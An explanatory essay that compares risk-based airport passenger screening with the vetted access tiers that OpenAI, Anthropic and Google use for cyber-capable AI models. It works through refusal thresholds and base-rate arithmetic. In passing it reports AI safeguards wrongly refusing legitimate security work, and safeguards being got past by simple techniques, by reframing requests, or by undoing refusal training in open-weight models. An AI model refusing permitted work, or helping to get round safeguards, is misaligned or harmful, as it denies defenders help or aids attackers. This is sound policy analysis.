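# Risk-based screening of users for access to cyber-capable AI models

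## How airports sort passengers and AI companies sort users

Risk-based screening means sorting people by the risk they seem to pose and treating the groups differently. American airlines have done this by computer since the late 1990s. Most passengers get a standard search, a few get a closer one, and those who have passed a background check get a lighter one. In 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic began sorting some of their users similarly. Their strongest models can find flaws in software and write working attacks that exploit them, and both companies withhold much of that ability from the general public. Security professionals can apply for a trusted tier, where the company lifts some of its restrictions after checking who they are.

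### The same request from two people

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems for a living, at the owner's request, so that the owner can repair the weak points before a criminal finds them. Both the tester and the criminal look for a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into control over the machine. If they ask an AI model for help, they may well type the same words, and the request does not include the contract that authorizes the tester's work.

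OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send this request before patching a product, but someone looking for a way into a system might send it too. The model cannot check whose code it is, even though the request says "my". Abilities such as finding vulnerabilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack.

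AI companies usually defend against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by running separate classifiers, which are programs that read the traffic and block what looks harmful. If a security professional and a criminal send the same request, a safeguard that looks only at the request must serve both or block both. Adding "I have the owner's permission" does not help, because the criminal can type that too. This problem does not arise for many requests, because they are plainly malicious, such as asking a model to steal passwords, or plainly fine, such as asking it to patch a known bug. It arises for the requests in between, which include a good deal of professional security work.

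Blocking both professionals and attackers falls hardest on the professionals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests, and SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that researchers who imitate hackers to study them were likely to run into those blocks. OpenAI conceded the same about its own safeguards in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). To serve a professional and block an attacker who sends the same request, a company needs information from outside the request, most obviously the person's identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) described OpenAI as moving in that direction, putting less weight on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them.

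### From CAPS to PreCheck

In the early 1970s, before airports began searching every passenger at checkpoints in 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used crude profiles to choose whom to search, according to *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service overview for the US Congress.

The idea returned as a computer program in the 1990s, when the main fear was bombs in luggage. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. Inspecting every bag was not feasible. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Technologies Deployed to Improve Aviation Security* (1999) estimated that US carriers flew more than 600 million passengers a year, with about a billion bags. In 1996 the FAA and Northwest Airlines started work on computer-assisted passenger screening (CAPS).

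The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security, known as the Gore Commission after its chairman, Vice President Al Gore, gave political backing to sorting passengers by risk. Its final report, in February 1997, recommended using information already available to separate the very large majority of passengers, who presented little or no risk, from a small minority who deserved more attention. In its first report, five months earlier, the commission had described this minority only as people who merited attention. It now called them people "about whom we do not know enough", which meant a passenger could be included for being unfamiliar, without having done anything suspicious.

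The commission's conditions were that the profile exclude race, religion and the national origin of US citizens, that each factor have a demonstrated link to risk, and that the resulting search be no more intrusive than one any passenger might face. It also wanted profiling to last only until explosives-detection machines were reliable and in full use.

All US carriers had to have CAPS running by the end of 1998. The program compared each reservation with criteria that FAA intelligence staff had drawn from past attackers, and classed the passenger as high-risk or low-risk. The criteria were secret, though press reports mentioned one-way tickets and payment in cash. Airlines then either scanned the bags of high-risk passengers, known as selectees, for explosives or made sure that each bag flew only if its owner did. Selectees averaged 3 to 8 percent of passengers, depending on the airline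 and route. The National Research Council thought the program effective but noted that nobody had a way to measure its effectiveness, and it asked the FAA to develop a quantitative measure.

The 9/11 Commission found that the program, by then known as CAPPS, selected ten of the nineteen hijackers on 11 September 2001 but did not stop them. According to the Commission, when CAPPS selected Mohamed Atta in Portland, Maine, the only consequence was that the airline held his checked bags off the plane until he had boarded. This did not hinder Atta, because he intended to board. Two years earlier, the National Research Council had written that matching bags to passengers would not stop a suicide bomber.

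The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks, planned a far more ambitious successor called CAPPS II. It would have searched government and commercial databases to confirm each passenger's identity and assigned each passenger a colour. Green passengers would have had the basic search, yellow passengers would have had an extra search, and red passengers would have been barred from flying. The TSA expected the share of passengers flagged to fall from about 15 percent to about 5 percent, according to *Homeland Security* (Elias, Krouse and Rappaport, 2005), a study for Congress. But Congress had made deployment conditional on eight steps, which included demonstrating the system's accuracy and giving passengers a way to correct errors. In February 2004 its auditors found that only one step was complete, the creation of an oversight board. They also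 warned that a terrorist using someone else's identity could get past the system. The European Union and the airlines were reluctant to hand over passenger data for testing. The TSA abandoned CAPPS II in 2004.

Its narrower replacement, Secure Flight, compares each passenger's full name and date of birth with government watch lists. While the TSA was developing it, Congress barred the agency from using algorithms that assign risk scores to passengers and from using commercial data beyond the airlines' own records. Secure Flight began on domestic flights in 2009 and on international flights in 2010. Watch-list matching can catch only people whom the government already suspects and has put on a list. On the morning of the September 11 attacks in 2001, the no-fly list had twelve names, and none of the hijackers was on it.

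The TSA opened PreCheck in October 2011 to identify low-risk passengers. Applicants submit fingerprints and identity documents, which the TSA checks against criminal, immigration and intelligence records. Those who pass may use a faster lane with a lighter search. An earlier scheme, Registered Traveler, opened at 19 airports in 2007 and also required extensive background checks. The TSA dropped those checks in 2008, on the grounds that they were not central to finding threats, and the scheme closed in 2009, two years before PreCheck reintroduced them.

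### Adding scrutiny and removing it

Profiling systems such as CAPS add scrutiny to the usual screening for passengers who look risky. Trusted-traveller programmes such as PreCheck remove some of the usual screening for people the authorities have vetted. A profiled passenger provides only the information needed for a normal booking and may never learn the result, whereas a trusted traveller applies, hands over personal details and agrees to an investigation.

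Errors also have different consequences under the two strategies. A false positive is a legitimate person whom a check wrongly flags, refuses or blocks, and a false negative is an attacker whom it wrongly clears or approves. Under profiling, a false positive gets an extra search and a false negative gets only the ordinary one. In a trusted-traveller programme, a wrongly refused applicant goes back to the ordinary queue, with some annoyance and perhaps a lost fee, but a wrongly approved attacker gets less than the ordinary search.

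That last possibility worried some of the people consulted for *Aviation Security* (2002), a study of the registered-traveller idea by GAO, Congress's audit office. They feared that such a programme would create new vulnerabilities. Supporters answered that lighter searches for known travellers would free staff to concentrate on the rest. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on how well the vetting works and what staff do with the time they save.

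### Measuring how well a check sorts people

A check's detection rate is the share of attackers it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. Neither figure means much without the base rate, which is the share of attackers among everyone screened.

CAPPS in September 2001 makes a workable example. In the 24 hours before the hijackings the program would have checked about 1.8 million passengers, and it singled out about 92,000 innocent ones, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. Put together with the 9/11 Commission's count of hijackers, the result looks like this:

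| | Selected | Not selected |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackers | 10 | 9 |
| Other passengers | about 92,000 | about 1.7 million |

The detection rate was 10 out of 19, or 53 percent, and the false positive rate was about 5 percent. Roughly one in 95,000 passengers was a hijacker, compared with about one in 9,200 selectees. Selectees were therefore about ten times as likely to be hijackers as passengers in general, but more than 99.9 percent of them were innocent. These are rough figures. CAPPS also selected some people at random, apparently including Atta, so the profile itself deserves a little less credit.

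The example also makes the system look better than it is, because the day was so unusual. The National Research Council assumed that a bomb would destroy one US airliner every ten years. With 600 million passengers a year and one bomber per bomb, one passenger in six billion would be a bomber. A check that caught every bomber but also flagged 5 percent of everyone else would flag about 300 million innocent passengers for each bomber.

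The operator of such a check can usually make it stricter or looser. If a program gives each passenger a risk score, the operator chooses the score at which extra scrutiny begins. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also subjects more innocent people to scrutiny. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the check flags nobody and both rates are zero to the point where it flags everybody and both are 100 percent.

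Selecting people at random gives a straight diagonal line between those two ends. Searching 5 percent of passengers this way would catch, on average, 5 percent of attackers, or about one of the nineteen. The CAPPS result, 53 percent detection at 5 percent false positives, lies far above that line. Changing the threshold only moves the operator along the curve. Raising the curve requires better information, which for passenger lists means better intelligence and accurate records, as Elias and colleagues observed. The graph doesn't show the base rate, so a check can have an excellent curve even when nearly everyone it flags is innocent.

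The same terms apply to screening users for access to AI models. A genuine penetration tester a company turns away is a false positive, and a criminal it approves is a false negative.

### The AI programmes

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot based on identity and trust, on 5 February 2026 alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it added tiers and announced plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In May it announced Daybreak, a wider cyber-defence initiative with Trusted Access as one of its levels, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence* (2026). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and it now treats Daybreak Access and Trusted Access for Cyber as the same programme.

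Anthropic began more narrowly, giving its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. Later that month it opened the Cyber Verification Program to security professionals who wanted to use the less powerful Opus 4.7 for work that its new safeguards might block. The programme had one level of access until October, when Anthropic split it into three tiers and added Mythos models (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

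Both companies' systems resemble PreCheck more than CAPS. Safeguards apply to everyone by default, but professionals can volunteer for vetting, and the companies lift some safeguards for those they approve. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can still use its generally available models, much as a rejected PreCheck applicant can still fly. Some restrictions remain even after approval. Anthropic forbids extortion and the mass destruction of data in all three tiers.

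Staff of the 9/11 Commission counted seven layers in the aviation defences of 2001, each a check that an attacker had to pass in succession. They listed passenger prescreening and the passenger checkpoint as separate layers. Prescreening is a judgement about the person, made in advance, while the checkpoint is an inspection of what the person is carrying. AI companies divide the work in the same way.

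| Part of the system | At the airport | In access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the person | Background check | Application review |
| Check at the point of use | Checkpoint | Safeguards (refusals and classifiers) |
| What that check should stop | Weapon or explosive | Harmful request |
| Lighter treatment after vetting | Trusted lane, such as PreCheck | Trusted tier |

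## Deciding which capabilities need a check

A company that wants to check its users must first decide which tasks call for a check. It can leave a task open to everyone, require approval for it, or refuse it to everyone. In the same way, an airport lets anyone take a book on board, lets an authorised police officer take a gun, and lets nobody take a bomb. Writing an exploit belongs in the approval category, like carrying the gun, because the danger depends on who is doing it.

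### What the companies restrict

Users can do routine programming work without a check. Anthropic requires no approval for reviewing code, patching known flaws or sorting security alerts by urgency. OpenAI allows much the same work without a check, along with threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system). Even this work is hard to separate from riskier uses, since a model that reviews code well will find flaws that an attacker could use.

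At the other extreme, Anthropic forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion, the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage and election interference. A professional's client would not want most of these outcomes either, so the ban does little to hinder professionals. Anthropic also forbids any request that states a malicious purpose, but this rule catches only attackers who reveal their intent.

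The tasks in between need approval. Anthropic divides them into three tiers and OpenAI into two. Google has a single programme, Fairwind, launched in September 2026. Flynn (2026), a Google vice-president, reported in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that it had more than 650 partners and that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and widely used technology platforms would come first. The rules in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* allow partners to simulate attacks with authorisation, analyse malware and reverse-engineer software (work out how it functions without its source code).

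| Programme and tier | Main tasks | Who can apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit on users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations | 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 users |
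| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Newest models keep their standard safeguards |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |
| Google, Fairwind | Finding and fixing flaws, simulated attacks, reverse engineering, malware analysis | Governments and other organisations | Internal security teams only |

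Anthropic and OpenAI both put penetration testing and exploit development in tiers that individuals cannot apply for, although OpenAI says some individuals may have Red access as an exception. An independent researcher with a long record of finding security flaws can therefore apply for no more access than a beginner.

The level of approval a user needs depends on the model as well as the task. Daybreak Blue users who want help triaging a vulnerability get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol they get the standard safeguards, and only Red users get reduced ones. OpenAI is in effect restricting combinations of task and model ability, so a request it allows on an older model may need higher approval on a newer one.

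Anthropic also distinguishes between work on an organisation's own systems, which every approved tier covers, and work for customers, which needs a separate approval. A security firm can get that approval if its own staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves, because it would not have checked the people typing the requests.

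### OpenAI's test of advanced requests

The descriptions of these tiers do not show how much each approval changes in practice. OpenAI published some evidence on this in August 2026.

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level guardrails, which run outside the model and screen requests, but keeps the model's trained refusals. Daybreak Red also gives access to separate models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

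To measure the difference, OpenAI put together requests for advanced offensive work and counted how often each model complied. The requested tasks included bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine and building exploit chains, which combine several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
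| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails raised the completion rate by half a percentage point. Switching to the model with different training raised it by another 93 points. For this kind of work, then, Blue approval adds almost nothing, and nearly all of the gain comes with Red. Blue may still help a team that analyses malware or triages flaws a great deal, since the guardrails could block that work too and the test did not cover it. But if OpenAI wrongly approves an attacker, the harm is far greater at Red than at Blue, so the Red check most needs to be good.

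The test measures how willing a model is to help, but not whether the resulting code works or how much damage anyone could do with it. OpenAI's tests of ability rank the models differently. On ExploitBench, where an AI agent must develop a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best under the standard limit on the number of steps. On ExploitGym, an easier test of the same kind, GPT-5.6-Cyber came out ahead. OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber capability, and neither reached its "Critical" level. The two models are therefore about equally able, even though one refused 98 percent of the advanced requests and the other accepted 95 percent.

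GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly every advanced request at Blue, yet it builds exploits very well in a benchmark at the same tier. One explanation is that refusals depend on how a request is presented, and an exercise in a controlled environment looks different from OpenAI's published example of a request for a tool that decrypts someone's browser cookies. If so, the 2.0 percent figure understates what a persistent Blue user could obtain.

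### Differential access and Project Glasswing

The idea behind these programmes is called "differential access", a term a group of researchers proposed in 2025. It means shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The researchers criticised developers for usually restricting capabilities based on how someone might misuse them, without asking which defenders needed them.

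The proposal has three options. Under "promote access", which suits low-risk capabilities, the developer releases the model openly or encourages defenders to use it. Under "manage access", the developer checks users and gives different groups different abilities. Under "deny by default", only a few selected defenders get the model. This option is for capabilities such as those that would let a small criminal group operate like a state.

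To choose among them, a developer first rates the model's skill in several areas of cyber work. The proposal borrows a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The scale runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then considers how securely the defenders could use the model and how much the rest of society depends on them. In the proposal's example of managed access, a major operating-system maker gets nearly full access. A smaller security firm may use the model to write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not to plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.

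For PreCheck, the TSA assesses whether a traveller is dangerous, not whether the trip will benefit anyone else. Under differential access, a company also considers how useful the applicant is, as OpenAI does when it weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Considering usefulness makes sense when a company can admit only a few users, because when an operating-system maker fixes a flaw, the fix reaches all its customers. But usefulness is not evidence of honesty, and a company that judges both in one decision may check an important applicant less thoroughly.

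Favouring large, capable organisations also leaves out some that most need help. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets, and many cannot afford even basic security tools. The 2025 proposal acknowledged this and suggested giving priority to suppliers who protect many such customers at once. It also warned that excessive restriction will leave defenders unprepared when an attacker steals or builds a powerful model.

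Project Glasswing is the strictest of these programmes so far and the closest to "deny by default". On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. According to *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026), roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got it. Nobody else could use the model, and Anthropic had no plan to release it generally. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

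Anthropic argued that a narrow release would give the makers of critical software time to fix flaws before other developers, including some less careful ones, reached the same level. It expected that to happen soon. This is a more modest aim than keeping the capability from attackers permanently, and Anthropic has since loosened the restriction in steps. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with dual-use cyber work blocked, and by October even individual researchers could apply to use Mythos models for defensive work. Google has also staged its releases. In October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Gemini 4 Argon was going first to trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program. A month later, Google opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google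 Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*.

Companies can also restrict a model's output and worry less about who is using it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs on Mythos 5 but doesn't let customers talk to the model, so they can't ask it for an exploit. The scanner returns a list of flaws in the code a customer selects, each with a severity rating and a suggested repair. Similarly, Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that governments and trusted partners would get its model 3.5 Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, a tool for repairing code.

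Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access. That seems right, though a list of unrepaired flaws would still be useful to an attacker who managed to scan someone else's code. Such a tool may be enough for a hospital that only wants its software fixed, and an AI company can offer it to many more customers than it could vet for direct access. A penetration tester still needs direct access to the model, because the job includes showing that a flaw is exploitable.

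### What attackers can get elsewhere

All of this assumes that an attacker whom a company turns away will be less able to attack. The benefit of a check is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best tool the attacker can get without passing a check.

The main alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Developers cannot monitor or ban people who run private copies. Training these models to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, since people with the parameters can often undo that training.

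In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to attack, then identified closed models that performed about as well. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, it matched a closed model from November 2025. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks.

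Price is no obstacle either. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Safeguards also did little to slow AISI's testers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the non-profit SaferAI.

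Some commentators concluded prematurely that restriction had become pointless. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI's own comparison was with models that predated Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had ever seen.

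That summer, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared the leading American models with Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the parameters. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much an attacker would have gained at the time by getting approved for access.

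| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete takeovers of that network | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

At the time, a check that kept attackers away from the closed models denied them nearly all the exploit capability that the test measured. It denied them less of the capability needed to attack the simulated network, since Kimi K3 got halfway through that attack on average and completed it once. That network had no defenders and the testers gave the model access at the start, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack. Its developer, Moonshot AI, later released the parameters, as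 TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirmed.

AISI had cautioned that its estimate of the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would match the April jump. If they did so at the usual pace, a match for Mythos Preview would appear between August and November, and one appeared in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

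This finding comes from employees of Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has an interest in presenting unguarded models as dangerous. But the research organisation Epoch AI reached a compatible result. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level the closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In a controlled test by Epoch, GLM-5.3 also built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The model found the flaws by analysing fixes that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received.

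Closed models have meanwhile improved. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built. Closed models are still ahead, but the gap is now at a higher level of ability. Restricting a model that is only as good as Mythos Preview was in April no longer denies attackers much, while restricting the newest models probably still does.

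A check on any particular capability therefore gives defenders months of extra time, and its benefit depends on how they use that time. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during theirs, but finding a flaw protects users only once they have installed the patch. The Firefox experiment suggests that the period between writing a patch and delivering it has become dangerous.

Airports can assume that a good security check will stay useful. Every airline passenger has to pass through the checkpoint, and anyone the staff turn away has no other way into the cabin. A would-be hijacker might choose a different target, such as a train, but the checkpoint still protects the aircraft. An AI company cannot make the same assumption, because people it turns away will soon be able to get the same capability elsewhere, for example by downloading another model.

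Aviation offers a precedent for a restriction with an end date, since the Gore Commission wanted passenger profiling only as a stopgap. An AI company could similarly review each restriction when an open-weight model reaches the same level, and the 2025 proposal suggested that developers might then prefer to promote access. Lifting the restriction immediately would be rash, because the least capable criminals may lack the skill and equipment to run a large open-weight model and would find a polished commercial service easier to use. But the case for making professionals wait for approval weakens as the alternatives improve.

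### Few tiers or many

A company could use a single trusted tier, as Anthropic did until October 2026, but that tier must suit everyone in it. If it includes exploit development, an employee who only analyses malware gets abilities the job does not require, and a criminal who steals that employee's account gets them too. If it excludes exploit development, penetration testers gain little from being approved.

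More tiers let Anthropic match access to the job and vary how thoroughly it checks applicants. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team decisions have recently taken longer. If everyone needed the longer review, a hospital's security team would wait behind penetration-testing firms for abilities it would never use. The limits of 75 and 25 users also restrict access, which leaves fewer accounts with dangerous abilities for an attacker to steal.

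But each added tier creates a boundary that the company has to define and defend, and the tasks do not divide neatly. Checking whether a reported flaw is real falls under Anthropic's Defense Access, while developing an exploit requires Red Team Access. Often the most convincing way to check a flaw is to exploit it. A defender with Defense Access may therefore need Red Team Access to finish the job, and the company must either refuse the request or allow some exploit development under Defense Access.

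Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI nominally has two trusted tiers, but Red users need a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to organisations that already had it. Safeguards also vary by model, and Daybreak has no effect until users switch it on. A professional whose request is refused may have the wrong tier, model or setting, or may have asked for something that OpenAI still blocks. Ruling out each possibility takes time, and the confusion also creates work for OpenAI's support staff.

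Airlines have sorted passengers into very few categories. CAPS had two, and CAPPS II would have had three, each with its own consequence at the airport. AI companies could reasonably apply a similar test: a separate tier is worth administering if the people in it have different needs and the company treats them differently. Anthropic's separation of defenders from penetration testers meets the first condition, because their daily work differs so much. OpenAI's Blue tier meets both for malware analysis and similar work, but a customer who applied for it hoping to develop exploits would notice almost no change.

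## Setting the threshold and correcting wrong refusals

Once a company has chosen which tasks need approval, it has to decide how suspicious an application must look before it turns the applicant down. The right threshold depends on how rare attackers are among applicants and on how much harm results from approving an attacker or refusing a legitimate user.

### Why most flagged applicants are legitimate

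Suppose 100,000 people apply for a trusted tier, 50 of them are attackers, and the company's check flags 90 percent of the attackers and 10 percent of the legitimate applicants. These numbers are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, and the real ones may be very different.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Legitimate applicants | 9,995 | 89,955 | 99,950 |
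| All applicants | 10,040 | 89,960 | 100,000 |

The check catches nine in ten attackers, but only 45 of the 10,040 people it flags, or 0.45 percent, are attackers. The rest are legitimate applicants. The check flags only a tenth of legitimate applicants, but they outnumber attackers by about 2,000 to one. CAPPS flagged mostly innocent passengers for the same reason.

The check still provides information. About one in 220 flagged applicants is an attacker, compared with one in 2,000 of all applicants and about one in 18,000 of those cleared. Whether one in 220 is enough to justify a refusal depends on how the harm of refusing a legitimate user compares with the harm of admitting an attacker.

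### When a refusal is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that an applicant is an attacker, A the cost of approving an attacker, and R the cost of refusing a legitimate applicant. Approving the applicant has an expected cost of p × A, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

p ÷ (1 − p) > R ÷ A

The company should refuse an applicant when the odds that the applicant is an attacker exceed the harm from a wrong refusal divided by the harm from a wrong approval.

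In the example, the odds that a flagged applicant is an attacker are 45 to 9,995, or about 1 to 222. Refusing flagged applicants is worthwhile only if a wrong approval costs more than about 222 times as much as a wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs $1,000 in lost work, the company should refuse them only if an approved attacker would do more than about $222,000 of damage on average. That average should include attackers who achieve nothing and exclude any damage attackers could have done with another model.

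The same rule applies to the applicants the check cleared. Their odds are 5 to 89,955, or about 1 to 18,000. If a wrong approval is more than 18,000 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the company should refuse them too, which means closing the tier. If it is less than 222 times as harmful, the company should approve everyone, including the people it flagged. The check is useful only when the ratio is between 222 and 18,000.

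The harm from a wrong approval, relative to the harm from a wrong refusal, will differ by tier. An attacker gains far more from Daybreak Red than from Daybreak Blue, so a doubt that justifies refusing a Red application may not justify refusing a Blue one. A wrong approval also does less harm as open-weight models catch up.

The number of attackers is the hardest input to estimate. With 500 attackers among the 100,000 applicants, the odds that a flagged person is an attacker would be 1 to 22, and with five attackers they would be 1 to 2,222. A company cannot count the attackers, because it will never catch some of those it approves and cannot easily tell those it refuses from the other people it refuses. The TSA had a similar problem, according to the Congressional Research Service, because it met so few terrorists that it struggled to find a suitable measure of how well its programmes worked.

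### Adding a second check

A second check can separate the flagged applicants further. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, meaning that a legitimate person whom one check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the other. If everyone took both checks, the expected results would be:

| Result | Attackers | Legitimate applicants | Odds of being an attacker |
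|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag the applicant | 40.5 | about 1,000 | 1 to 25 |
| One check flags the applicant | 9 | about 17,990 | 1 to 2,000 |
| Neither check flags the applicant | 0.5 | about 80,960 | 1 to 162,000 |

If a company refuses only applicants whom both checks flag, it will wrongly refuse about 1,000 people instead of 9,995, but nine or ten attackers will get through instead of five. Refusing those applicants is worthwhile if approving an attacker does more than 25 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate applicant. If the company refuses anyone whom either check flags, it will probably let in at most one attacker but turn away almost 19,000 legitimate applicants.

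Requiring two flags is also cheaper than requiring two clearances, because only the 10,040 people flagged by the first check need the second, rather than the 89,960 it cleared.

Independence is hard to achieve. If both checks look for a public record of security work, both will flag a capable newcomer who has none. In the worst case, the second check repeats every mistake of the first, and all 9,995 people stay refused. The second check helps most when it uses different evidence from the first, such as a call to a client the applicant has worked for.

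### What each mistake costs

A flagged airline passenger usually loses only a few minutes, so airports can act on very weak evidence. Under the National Research Council's assumptions, a check that flags 5 percent of passengers leads to about 300 million extra searches for every bomber it finds. If we also assume that each search costs $10 in time and wages, finding one bomber costs $3 billion. A government might pay that to save an airliner and everyone aboard. If the airport barred flagged passengers from flying instead of searching them, nobody could defend a check with so many false alarms.

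A refused security professional loses more than a few minutes of work, but keeps access to the general models. Anthropic also gives rejected applicants any lower tier they qualify for. For example, someone who applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets Defense Access while the review continues. This makes a wrong refusal less harmful, so Anthropic can reasonably be stricter about the higher tier.

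Anthropic also softens the blocks on individual requests. When the safeguards on Claude Fable, its strongest model for the general public, block a cyber request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a rough idea of what the user loses. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester may get little help from either model.

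Wrong refusals can also harm people other than the user. If a hospital's security team cannot get help with a piece of malware, its patients are at risk too. Wrong refusals can also drive defenders to other suppliers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept intervening. Some of those users may switch to models with weaker safeguards, which would not improve security.

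The largest refusal so far affected every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after their release, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) reports that, during the suspension, roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders called on the government to reverse the ban, arguing that it disarmed defenders while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 filled the gap.

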